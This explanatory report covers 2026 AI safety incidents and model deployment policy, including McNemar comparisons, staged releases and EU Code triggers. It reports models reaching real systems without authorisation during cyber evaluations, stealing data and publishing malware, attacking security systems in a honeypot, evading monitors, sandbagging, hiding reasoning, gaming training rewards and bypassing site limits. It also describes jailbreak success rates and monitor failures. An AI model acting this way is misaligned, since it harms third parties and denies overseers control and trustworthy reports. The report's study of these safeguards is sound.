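The evidence is stronger for some safeguards than for others. When testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. That still lets through about one in twelve. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried eight of these prompts would have about an even chance of getting past the model at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). Attempts aren't really independent, but refusals alone wouldn't stop a patient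 attacker. OpenAI also has further filters behind the model.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI built a honeypot from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. The test checked whether a model struggling with its task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Sol's result shows that the test can provoke the behaviour, so Astra's clean result is more informative than one on an untried test. But it doesn't prove that Astra would never attack, and Astra may have recognised the honeypot.

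That possibility is harder to dismiss because Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI notes that it mostly saw this when the model was instructed to do it, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. Still, the company's main new control depends partly on reading the model's reasoning, which is less revealing in Astra, the model that made the control necessary.

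On 22 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI also added results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations to the model's system card, according to the card's list of revisions (OpenAI, 2026). Updating a test is good practice, but only the earlier versions were available when OpenAI decided to release the model.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. Anthropic started the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, as soon as it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it made public on 30 July.

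The review covered 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 took data from a company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that outside systems then ran. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

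All three incidents happened in environments that Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built for exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

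Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate may be low more because the models lacked opportunity than because they behaved well, since a model can attack a real company only if it can reach one and has some reason to try.

The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. On 9 September, Anthropic reported a much wider search of about 481 million records, including records from training, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and agents working for other agents. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records, about 2%, that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This wider search found the same four incidents and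 no others as severe.

The second search is far more convincing than the first, partly because it rediscovered all the cases Anthropic already knew about. It could still miss things, because it began with signs of internet access rather than looking for every kind of misbehaviour, and because a Claude model did the final reading.

### An error in a setting, or in the model?

Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had written that it thought the systems were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that it was on the real internet and had kept finding reasons to discount it. Anthropic now described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

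The right control depends on the diagnosis. If the only problem was an open connection, Anthropic could close it and check the settings more carefully next time. If the models will do harm to finish a task, another mistake in the settings could have the same result, so Anthropic needs several controls, with the others still working when one fails.

Researchers restarted the recorded runs from various points and edited what the models saw, to find out how they would have acted under other conditions. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. When Mythos 5 was given stronger signs that the environment was real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same, and it backed off only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped during the original incident, the best-looking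 of July's cases, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

### New monitoring and new rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones too. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, which are the tasks and grading systems used to train its models. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review.

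Anthropic's monitoring had missed much the same kind of work as OpenAI's. The company had spent months improving security and watching its internal coding agents, but it watched only some high-risk evaluations as they ran. For the rest, it generally reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. It paid least attention to tests at outside companies, where all four incidents had happened.

One result was the blocking monitor described earlier, which stops a dangerous tool call before it runs. Anthropic also moved high-risk cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and extended its after-the-fact review of records to most other internal use of agents.

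Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Besides the rules on sandboxes and network settings, there are three that deal with the test itself:

- The tester should confirm that the task has a solution. A model that faces an impossible task, or a target that is offline, is more likely to look for a way out of the exercise.
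- Every prompt should state what is in scope. It should give the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and avoid claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor that knows the scope should watch each run, alert a person to any violation and end the exercise.

The rule about wording comes directly from the incidents. A statement that there is no internet becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, and then gives the model a reason to think that real systems are simulated. An instruction not to use the internet stays valid either way. The result with Opus 4.7 suggests that clear limits help, but they aren't enough by themselves. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built, where the only solution was outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did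 so about 30% of the time.

The newer models are better, but it would still be risky to test them with an open internet connection. Anthropic is cautious about the 30% because both models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this exercise. That is somewhat reassuring, but Mythos 5 had also written that the real internet was simulated.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new blocking monitors detected the behaviour reliably. The cyber filters that customers get with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and the filters for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of them. One new monitor, which reads the records afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

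These replays are the most direct evidence that any of Anthropic's changes worked, because they tested the new controls on the actual failures. But there were few incidents, and the people who built the monitors had already studied them, so the replays can't show how the monitors would perform on an unfamiliar kind of failure.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule could let a run continue for an hour, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble and its staff then have up to 30 minutes to dismiss the alarm. Mythos 5's malicious software was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. When harm spreads this quickly, a control has to act before the tool call runs. OpenAI's monitor for Astra's customers can stop a task automatically, but the system OpenAI described in August for research relied on people to make the final decision.

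### Changes to training

Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training contributed to the incidents. If a model can earn a reward by cheating, or is given a task that it can complete only by cheating, it can learn that finishing the task matters more than obeying limits on how to do it.

Monitoring had already led Anthropic to interrupt training twice in 2026. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, so it threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model. By April, its staff were producing training environments faster than they could check them, and Anthropic froze all changes to those environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for broken tasks, incorrect settings or rewards that a model could win by cheating. It returned these environments to training only after they were repaired.

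To test how the flawed environments might have affected a model, researchers deliberately trained one on 80 environments that a model had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the trained model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model did not behave nearly as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence that the freeze removed a real danger. It doesn't show that the flaws that slipped through caused the July incidents, and Anthropic's later analysis found no single root cause.

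### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The internet connection at AISI was deliberate, whereas the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic might look like sandboxing lapses by the two companies. AISI routinely allowed internet access in cyber tests at the time because a realistic test gives a better idea of what a model can do.

AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour of discovery. It had run a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to a passage from AISI's account quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026).

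According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5, running without the cyber safeguards that general customers get, took such actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). All the other models together did so in one of the remaining 79 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that an outsider maintained.

The 21% figure is probably a better guide to how Mythos 5 behaves near an open connection than Anthropic's one run in 23,500, but it comes from one challenge and may not apply to others. It also shows what the shop would gain from a test that gives the agent a chance to misbehave.

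AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. AISI (2026) later reported that no real-world harm had resulted and that it had since done extensive work on its sandboxes, monitoring and general security. Even before these changes, AISI responded quickly. Its security team noticed the transfers during a routine evaluation, whereas Anthropic learned of its incidents months afterwards.

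AISI's researchers then repeated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that it thinks the test is a simulation. This is a sensible rule for any gate, because otherwise a sentence in the model's reasoning could excuse every failure, and the people who want to release the model would have a reason to believe the excuse.

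### Anthropic cuts off the live web

The rules of 31 August were about cyber evaluations. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder problems in a wider range of work. Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

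Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. The September search had looked for incidents at least as severe as the hacking, so these cases don't contradict its clean result.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This is the same choice as removing the refund agent's lookup tool, and it suits such varied failures.

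The change makes the tests less realistic, because customers' agents use the live web and a test on copied or invented sites may miss behaviour that only real sites bring out. The change also addresses only part of the finding, since some of the cases came from staff using Claude in their ordinary work. Those uses still depend on monitoring, permissions and the model's own judgement.

### The pause on new releases

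On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers meant to stop misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause has delayed some launches and will last until Anthropic has improved the classifiers. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

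This finding was about a safeguard. Even if a model is no more dangerous than its developer expected, it can be unfit for release because its filter lets too much through. Anthropic's written policy asks for protection against weapons misuse at least as strong as the current protection, and a new model could meet that requirement with the old filters. The company asked for better filters because the models are more capable, which seems to go further than its policy required. Outsiders can't tell how much further, because Amodei referred to a standard without giving a figure for it.

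Amodei announced a separate delay in the same essay. Anthropic put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had triggered it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's voluntary steps as a first demonstration of rules that Amodei wants legislators to adopt for every developer. The training delay may well be useful, but it was a decision about pace, and no test result determined its length.

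### New limits on code-breaking

The latest change concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages private. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days later, Anthropic announced new safeguards and a change to its usage policy.

Under Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December 2026, customers may no longer use Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. The update cites the "accelerating mathematical capabilities" of advanced models as the reason and links to the joint statement. Filters on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 enforce the ban. People can still add encryption to an app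 or fix bugs in cryptographic code.

Anthropic usually handles dangerous cyber abilities by giving vetted users more freedom, but these filters apply to all customers, including those in its Cyber Verification Program. One plausible reason is that a security team can repair its own software after an attack tool finds a flaw, but not a weakness in an algorithm that the whole internet uses. Even a trustworthy researcher might create a danger by publishing the method.

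Anthropic expects the filters to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus. Some of those sessions will be harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that the filters may block work in number theory, complexity theory, or the design of new cryptography. At that rate, most customers won't notice the change, but the figure doesn't measure how many forbidden requests get through.

### Which changes did a rule require?

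| Change | What the company's safety framework required | Evidence that the change works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused work that fell short | Safeguards during development at Critical, but no published standard for them | Better results than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, alongside weaker monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident | No specific rule for such an incident | The pause gave it time to isolate and monitor its research systems |
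| Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July | No specific rule | It ended the exposure at once |
| Anthropic added a blocking monitor and rules for outside testers | No specific rule | The monitor reliably caught the behaviour from the earlier incidents |
| Anthropic cut live web access from internal evaluations | No specific rule | It closes the route in evaluations, but not in internal use |
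| Anthropic paused general releases | Protection at least as strong as at present | Too early to tell |
| Anthropic restricted code-breaking | None of its four thresholds covers cryptography | An estimate of how many sessions it affects |

Only the first change followed clearly from a rule in force before the finding, and even there OpenAI had to decide what the rule meant while Astra was waiting. The other changes were responses to events that the frameworks didn't provide for. Both frameworks tie their main requirements to what a model can do, but the July incidents depended just as much on a wrong network setting, missing monitoring and a model's propensity to cause harm.

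Improvising did not make these decisions slower or weaker. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of trouble, as fast as any rule could have worked. However, an improvised decision depends on who is in charge that day and what they expect to lose by it. An organisation loses much less by stopping a set of tests for a few weeks than by stopping a major release. A written rule could require what Anthropic did. If a model reached a real system without permission, all tests of that type would stop the same day and resume after the organisation had found the cause and checked the repair.

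OpenAI and Anthropic have since turned some of their improvised responses into rules of this kind. A team at OpenAI now has a set task 30 minutes after an alarm, and an outside tester of Anthropic's models has set checks to make before a run. The condition for ending the November pause is less definite, and the people who chose it will also decide when the filters have met it.

A few months without a reported incident would not prove that the new controls work. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January, but the company did not find it until August, after a search meant to cover such cases had missed it.

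## What must be tested again when the model changes?

The online shop chose its refund settings after 1,500 runs with one model, one set of instructions and one set of tools. If any of these changes, the results come from a system the shop no longer runs. The shop can't practically repeat every test after every small edit, so its policy has to specify which events require it to reconsider a decision and how much testing each one requires.

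| Event | Why the old result may no longer hold | What the shop runs again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | It may fail on different cases, even if it fails less often | Everything, in stages |
| Further training of the same model | Training for one skill can alter behaviour elsewhere | Everything, in stages |
| A new tool or data source | The agent can now do harm that was impossible in the earlier tests | Tests of the tool, of its combinations with older tools, and of the controls |
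| A changed prompt or harness | One instruction can affect many decisions | The most important cases and a random sample of the rest |
| A wider group of users | New customers make requests that the test cases don't cover | The full suite, with new cases for that group |
| An incident | The tests or the controls missed something | The failed case, close variants of it, and the control that should have stopped it |
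| Six months without a full test | Customers have found new stories, and testers have found better methods | The full suite, with fresh cases |

A control designed for the old model can also miss the new model's errors. The shop has staff approve refunds over $50 because the current agent accepts weak claims about damaged goods. A new model might judge those claims well but mishandle small refunds for gifts, which the harness pays automatically.

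### The triggers that developers have written down

The most detailed public list comes from the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how developers of the most powerful models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties took effect in August 2025 and enforcement is due to follow a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

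A developer that signs must write a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the explanation has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples:

- A condition has come about that the developer named in advance as one that would undermine the explanation.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change, for example through further training or more computing power per answer.
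- People use the model differently, or the developer has built it into new systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has had a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better test methods or other new evidence suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. It must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is due for release in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

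OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it meets such legal requirements, has similar triggers. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report for its most capable models, but this decision may not lead to new tests.

OpenAI's exceptions are also a little wider than the Code's. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and doesn't mention tendencies or tools, so a model that gained a powerful tool but no new skill might not need an update at six months. OpenAI's separate trigger for new uses that materially increase risk may close this gap. The document is also only a public summary of the framework OpenAI uses for the EU.

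Between full assessments, the Code requires lighter tests at "trigger points" that each developer chooses. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run such tests, for example when it releases an updated model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, is more specific. Its imaginary developer tests its model after each doubling of effective compute (the amount of computing, adjusted for how efficiently training uses it) and after each later phase of training. It also tests before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it to run significant internal operations. METR does not present the template as its ideal, but testing before a model gets a new tool is clearly better than testing afterwards.

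A short interval between tests can make them worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and said the delay had let its teams better draw out the models' abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so testing every six months could miss a whole version. Testing at fixed intervals is most useful for catching slow changes that nobody announces, such as customers learning which stories work.

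### Pinning a version, and losing it

Version pinning means naming one exact model version in every request, so that the supplier can't switch the shop to another without notice. Without a pin, an upgrade can happen automatically. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, from the tracking service Change Radar, reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before it retired them. An automatic upgrade keeps the support desk open but leaves refund decisions to a model the shop has never tested.

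Customers can pin a model only for as long as the supplier offers it. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, after which requests to it fail. The retirement covered both the undated model name and the dated one that a careful customer would pin. Retirements can also disrupt customers who never chose a model. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned users of its automation platform that workflows built on two older Claude models would stop working that day.

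OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 six months' notice, ending on 11 December 2026. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from 14 October to 14 January, and a poster on its community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

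A platform that resells models can drop them even sooner. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Claude Opus 4.5 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September, and suggested Opus 4.7, 4.8 or 5 instead. On 3 September, it announced that it would remove Opus 4.7 in October. AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) reported in November that GitHub had also deprecated Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 for business customers. A company that took GitHub's advice in July had to move again within about three and a half months, whichever replacement it picked. Anthropic still lists all three replacements as active, with no retirement before April 2027.

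Pinning also keeps only the model the same, and the filters around it can still change. When Anthropic restricted code-breaking in December, its new filters changed what customers could get from Opus 5.5 under the same name. The software interface can change too. Anthropic's newer models reject "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, so a shop that had set it low can't test the replacement under the old conditions.

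Once the supplier retires a model, the shop still has the old scores, but it can't run the old model on new test cases to see whether it would have made the same mistakes as the new one. The shop should run the old model several times on the full suite before the retirement date and keep the complete logs. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids this problem, but it has to maintain the servers and the model's safeguards itself.

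### Comparing two models case by case

Suppose the shop runs both models on the same 500 cases. The old model passes 460 (92%) and the new one 465 (93%). A manager who saw only those scores would probably approve the switch. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes developers who see a combined score move by a few points and have no idea why. They often prefer behavioural tests, which check whether the agent did a particular thing the team expects.

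Matching the results case by case shows what changed:

| | New model passes | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 440 | 20 | 460 |
| Old model fails | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 465 | 35 | 500 |

The new model fixes 25 of the old model's failures but introduces 20 regressions, cases that the old model handled correctly. More than half of its 35 failures are therefore new. Fixing five cases and breaking none would produce the same averages but be a much safer upgrade.

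McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, estimates whether luck could explain the difference. It ignores the 455 cases on which the models agree, because they can't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 45 would be as likely to be a fix as a regression, like 45 tosses of a fair coin. With b regressions and c fixes, the statistic is

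(b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 25)² / 45 ≈ 0.56

The test statistic would have to reach 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The difference is also not significant by an exact calculation, since two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 25 to 20 about 55% of the time. With 45 changed cases, the split would have to be about 30 to 15 for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

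The 95% range for the difference runs from 1.6 points worse to 3.6 points better, so the shop can't tell from these cases whether the new model is better than the old one, worse, or equally good.

Some of the 45 changes may also come from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose that, for 200 of the cases, either model has a 90% chance of passing each time it is run. One run of each model would then produce about 18 regressions and 18 fixes (200 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the models were identical. The shop can measure this variation by running the old model twice and counting how many verdicts change. It can then rerun each apparent regression ten times on both models to see which are real.

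McNemar's test also gives every case the same weight. Suppose most of the 25 fixes are refunds that the old model needlessly passed to staff, who spent a few minutes on each, but in one of the 20 regressions the new model tells a customer exactly what to say to get a forbidden refund. The customer could post that online, and hundreds of people could use it before anyone noticed. The shop should hold the release because of that one case, regardless of the average result.

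A deployment policy can include a short list of "must-pass" cases, chosen before the team compares the old and new models, for the harm that failing them would cause. A single failure blocks the release until the team repairs the agent or adds a control that stops the harm, and then tests again. The list has to be short because even a very good agent sometimes fails. With 100 must-pass cases and ten runs of each, an agent that fails once in a thousand runs has a 63% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A rule that strict would block most releases, and staff would soon look for ways around it.

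### Releasing in stages

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the results before they switch. For an agent that pays out money, that comparison is only an early step. Each stage below exposes the shop to a little more risk than the last, and the tests that need the fewest resources come first so that a bad model fails early.

| Stage | What the shop does | Condition for moving on |
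|---|---|---|
| Fast automated tests | Runs the must-pass cases and a few dozen ordinary ones | No must-pass failure |
| Full suite | Runs the 500-case comparison and the refund trials | Error bounds within the limits, and a person has read every regression |
| Expert testing | Has experienced support staff try to talk the agent into forbidden refunds | No serious failure that gets past the controls |
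| Trial without power to act | Sends the new model copies of real requests and records what it would have done | Staff have reviewed every disagreement with the old model |
| Small share of traffic | Gives the new model a twentieth of customers, and staff check every refund | At most one forbidden refund in 473 small refunds |
| Full use | Gives it all customers and keeps the old model ready | |

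The trial without power to act uses real requests at almost no risk, but it works poorly for long conversations because the customer is replying to the old model. If the new model would have asked a different question, nobody knows how the customer would have answered. The trial is therefore best for judging single decisions, such as whether to pay once all the facts have been collected.

The stage with real customers takes 24 days, because it needs 473 small refunds and the new model handles only 20 a day, a twentieth of the shop's 400. At three minutes each, checking them takes an hour of staff time a day. The shop could finish sooner by sending the new model more customers, but a failure would then affect more of them.

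Before the release, the policy should also state when the shop will go back to the old model. It might do so after a second forbidden refund, or at once if the agent coaches a customer or the refund check stops working. The shop has to restore the old prompt and rules too, because the team will have adjusted them for the new model. An engineer should practise the switch before the new model serves real customers. Going back stops further losses but doesn't recover refunds already paid.

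It also requires the old model to still be available. With Sonnet 4.5, a shop that started the day it got the notice and spent a week each on automated tests, expert testing and the trial would have reached real customers on 21 October. Those 24 days would have ended on 14 November, leaving 16 days to go back to the old model if needed. A shop that started in November would have had to skip stages or switch without being able to go back.

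Some companies plan for much less time. GitLab, which makes software for developers, aims to deliver a validation report within five business days when it already uses the supplier, and within 15 when it doesn't. Moving customer-facing features to a new model host requires 30 days' notice, half the period Anthropic guarantees. For urgent open-source models, GitLab has a quicker process that starts with a small set of prompts and ends on the fifth day with a decision on whether to go ahead. GitLab's validation reports mainly cover speed, cost, legal terms and the quality of answers. Five days may be enough for that, but a shop whose agent can move money also needs to test the controls.

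### Keeping the tests useful

An incident provides a ready-made test case, usually a realistic one. In its training material for developers, Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write the permanent test for it. In that material, the test suite also runs on a schedule, and any change to the agent's instruction files that lowers the pass rate is reviewed before it goes live. One example test, from an insurer's customer portal, checks that code for showing a claim's status doesn't put personal information in the logs.

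To turn a wrongful refund into a test, the shop recreates the order, the customer's messages and the state of the database, with the names changed. Then it runs the test on the system that failed. If that system passes every time, the test doesn't reproduce whatever caused the incident. The team should also write a few variants with different products, amounts and wording, because a fix that works only on the original case won't prevent the next wrongful refund.

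Test cases become outdated when the right answer changes. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, the agent should pay some refunds that the test cases treat as "too old", so an agent that follows the new policy will fail those cases. Cases also lose their value when every model passes them. The shop can move those to a smaller set that it runs less often, unless they test for serious harm.

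A test can leak if its cases appear online, where a developer may train on them by accident, as OpenAI suspected with the flaws in ExploitBench. In a small company, tests more often leak when an engineer reads a failed case, adds a sentence to the prompt to fix it and runs the same case again. After a year of this, the agent may do well on the suite without doing any better with customers.

The shop can detect this by keeping 100 cases hidden from anyone who edits the prompt. If the agent passes 95% of the visible cases and 80% of the hidden ones, the visible score is probably too high. A difference of two or three points would mean little, because a score of 80% on 100 cases is uncertain by about eight points either way. The hidden cases also need replacing from time to time, because every decision to keep a prompt that scored well on them leaks a little information about them.

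The grader can change as well, because many teams use a language model to grade answers and suppliers retire those models too. AI in Testing Daily warns that a new grader may be stricter or more lenient, so the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Before the old grader is retired, both should grade the same few hundred logs, and a person should judge the disagreements. The shop's refund trials avoid this problem because an ordinary program checks whether the money moved. But if someone else runs the evaluation harness, they can shut it down. OpenAI plans to close its evaluation service on 30 November 2026 and has told customers to move to another tool, so a team should keep its cases and results in files that it controls.

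### When a good result justifies loosening a control

The shop's staff spend two and a half hours a day approving large refunds, and if the new agent rarely gets one wrong, they could spend that time on harder cases. But a good test result alone isn't enough to justify ending the approvals, since the agent may have recognised the test.

The approval queue provides better evidence. At 50 large refunds a day, the shop collects 1,000 real proposals in 20 days, each with a decision from staff, and no wrong payment goes out unless staff miss it. If staff reject four proposals as forbidden, the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate is about 0.9%, just below the shop's limit of 1%. But staff miss some errors. If they catch nine in ten, the bound rises to just over 1%, so the shop could accept only three rejections.

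Even then, it would be safer to raise the limit for automatic payment from $50 to $100 than to remove it. The shop needs separate evidence for refunds in that range. If half of the large refunds are under $100, it needs 40 days to collect 1,000 of them. After the change, staff can keep checking one payment in ten, since customers may invent new stories once they learn that nobody reads a claim before it is paid.

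The shop also shouldn't loosen a control on the day it switches models. If losses rose the following week, the shop couldn't tell which change had caused them. The new model should first work under the old controls for a few weeks.

One serious failure is enough to tighten a control, but loosening it takes weeks of good results, so old restrictions can easily pile up. The policy should name a person to review each restriction when a new model arrives and propose dropping those that no longer prevent anything.

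### Retesting everything or only what changed

Full retesting is slow, which is a problem especially for developers. An expert study of whether a model helps with weapons can take weeks, and a developer may update a model several times in that period. OpenAI gave this as a reason for building automated tests when it announced its revised Preparedness Framework in 2025. By then it could improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It kept the slower expert studies partly to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

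The Code also lets developers reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the Code's clause on safer models with a family of three models. If the developer has shown that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller ones, it can focus most of its testing on the largest. This is sensible for dangerous abilities, which a smaller model usually has to a lesser degree. The argument is weaker for careless mistakes, because a less capable model may misread a refund policy that the larger one understands.

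Testing only what changed also requires knowing what changed. A developer has a record of the new training data and can make a reasonable guess. The shop gets only a new model name and a list of improvements, so it has to treat everything about the model as changed. When the shop makes its own edits, it knows which sentence is different but not which decisions that sentence will affect. For example, a model that published customer data cited the instruction in Codex to keep working until the problem was solved, though that instruction had nothing to do with customer data.

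For a small edit, the shop can run the must-pass cases and a random 100 of the 500 ordinary ones. If the edit has broken 20 of the 500, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it has broken only one, the chance is 20%. A random sample will usually reveal widespread damage but can easily miss a single serious regression, so the must-pass cases have to run every time.

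Small edits can also add up. If the shop changes its prompt 30 times in a year and each change lowers the pass rate by 0.2 points, no comparison with the previous version will detect the loss, but by the end of the year the pass rate will be six points lower. The shop should therefore use the full suite to compare the current agent with the version it last approved after a full test, not just with the previous version.

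## What should an organisation that uses other companies' models write down?

The shop now has a refund rule in code, a set of trials, a plan for releasing new models and a list of events that require a retest. If the engineer who built these leaves, the next person to upgrade the model may not know about many of them. A deployment policy puts them in one document. It must state which systems it covers, how the organisation sorts uses by risk, which tests and thresholds apply at each risk level, and which control follows from each result. It must also state who decides, who may grant an exception and for how long, what staff record, and when an approval expires.

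*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), is the closest to a complete template. It sets out tests, minimum scores and controls for each of four risk levels. Its language is firm ("mandatory commitments"), but the page that links to it, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, is an alpha version labelled "not an official GOV.UK page". Other organisations can borrow from it as a draft, but should not cite it as evidence of how British departments work.

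NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is far more general. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote it for voluntary use with any AI system. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). arc42's *NIST AI RMF* points out that the framework defines a process rather than a fixed set of controls. An organisation could follow it fully and still have to set every threshold itself. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. According to the summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, the profile covers 12 risks, including data privacy and confabulation, in which a model presents invented facts as true. The shop could use that list to find gaps in its tests, since its refund trials wouldn't catch an agent that invents a warranty.

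NIST was still revising the main framework in August 2026. That month it also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. The method should help them gather better evidence, but they will still have to decide how good a result must be and what to do if it falls short.

### Which systems, and how much risk

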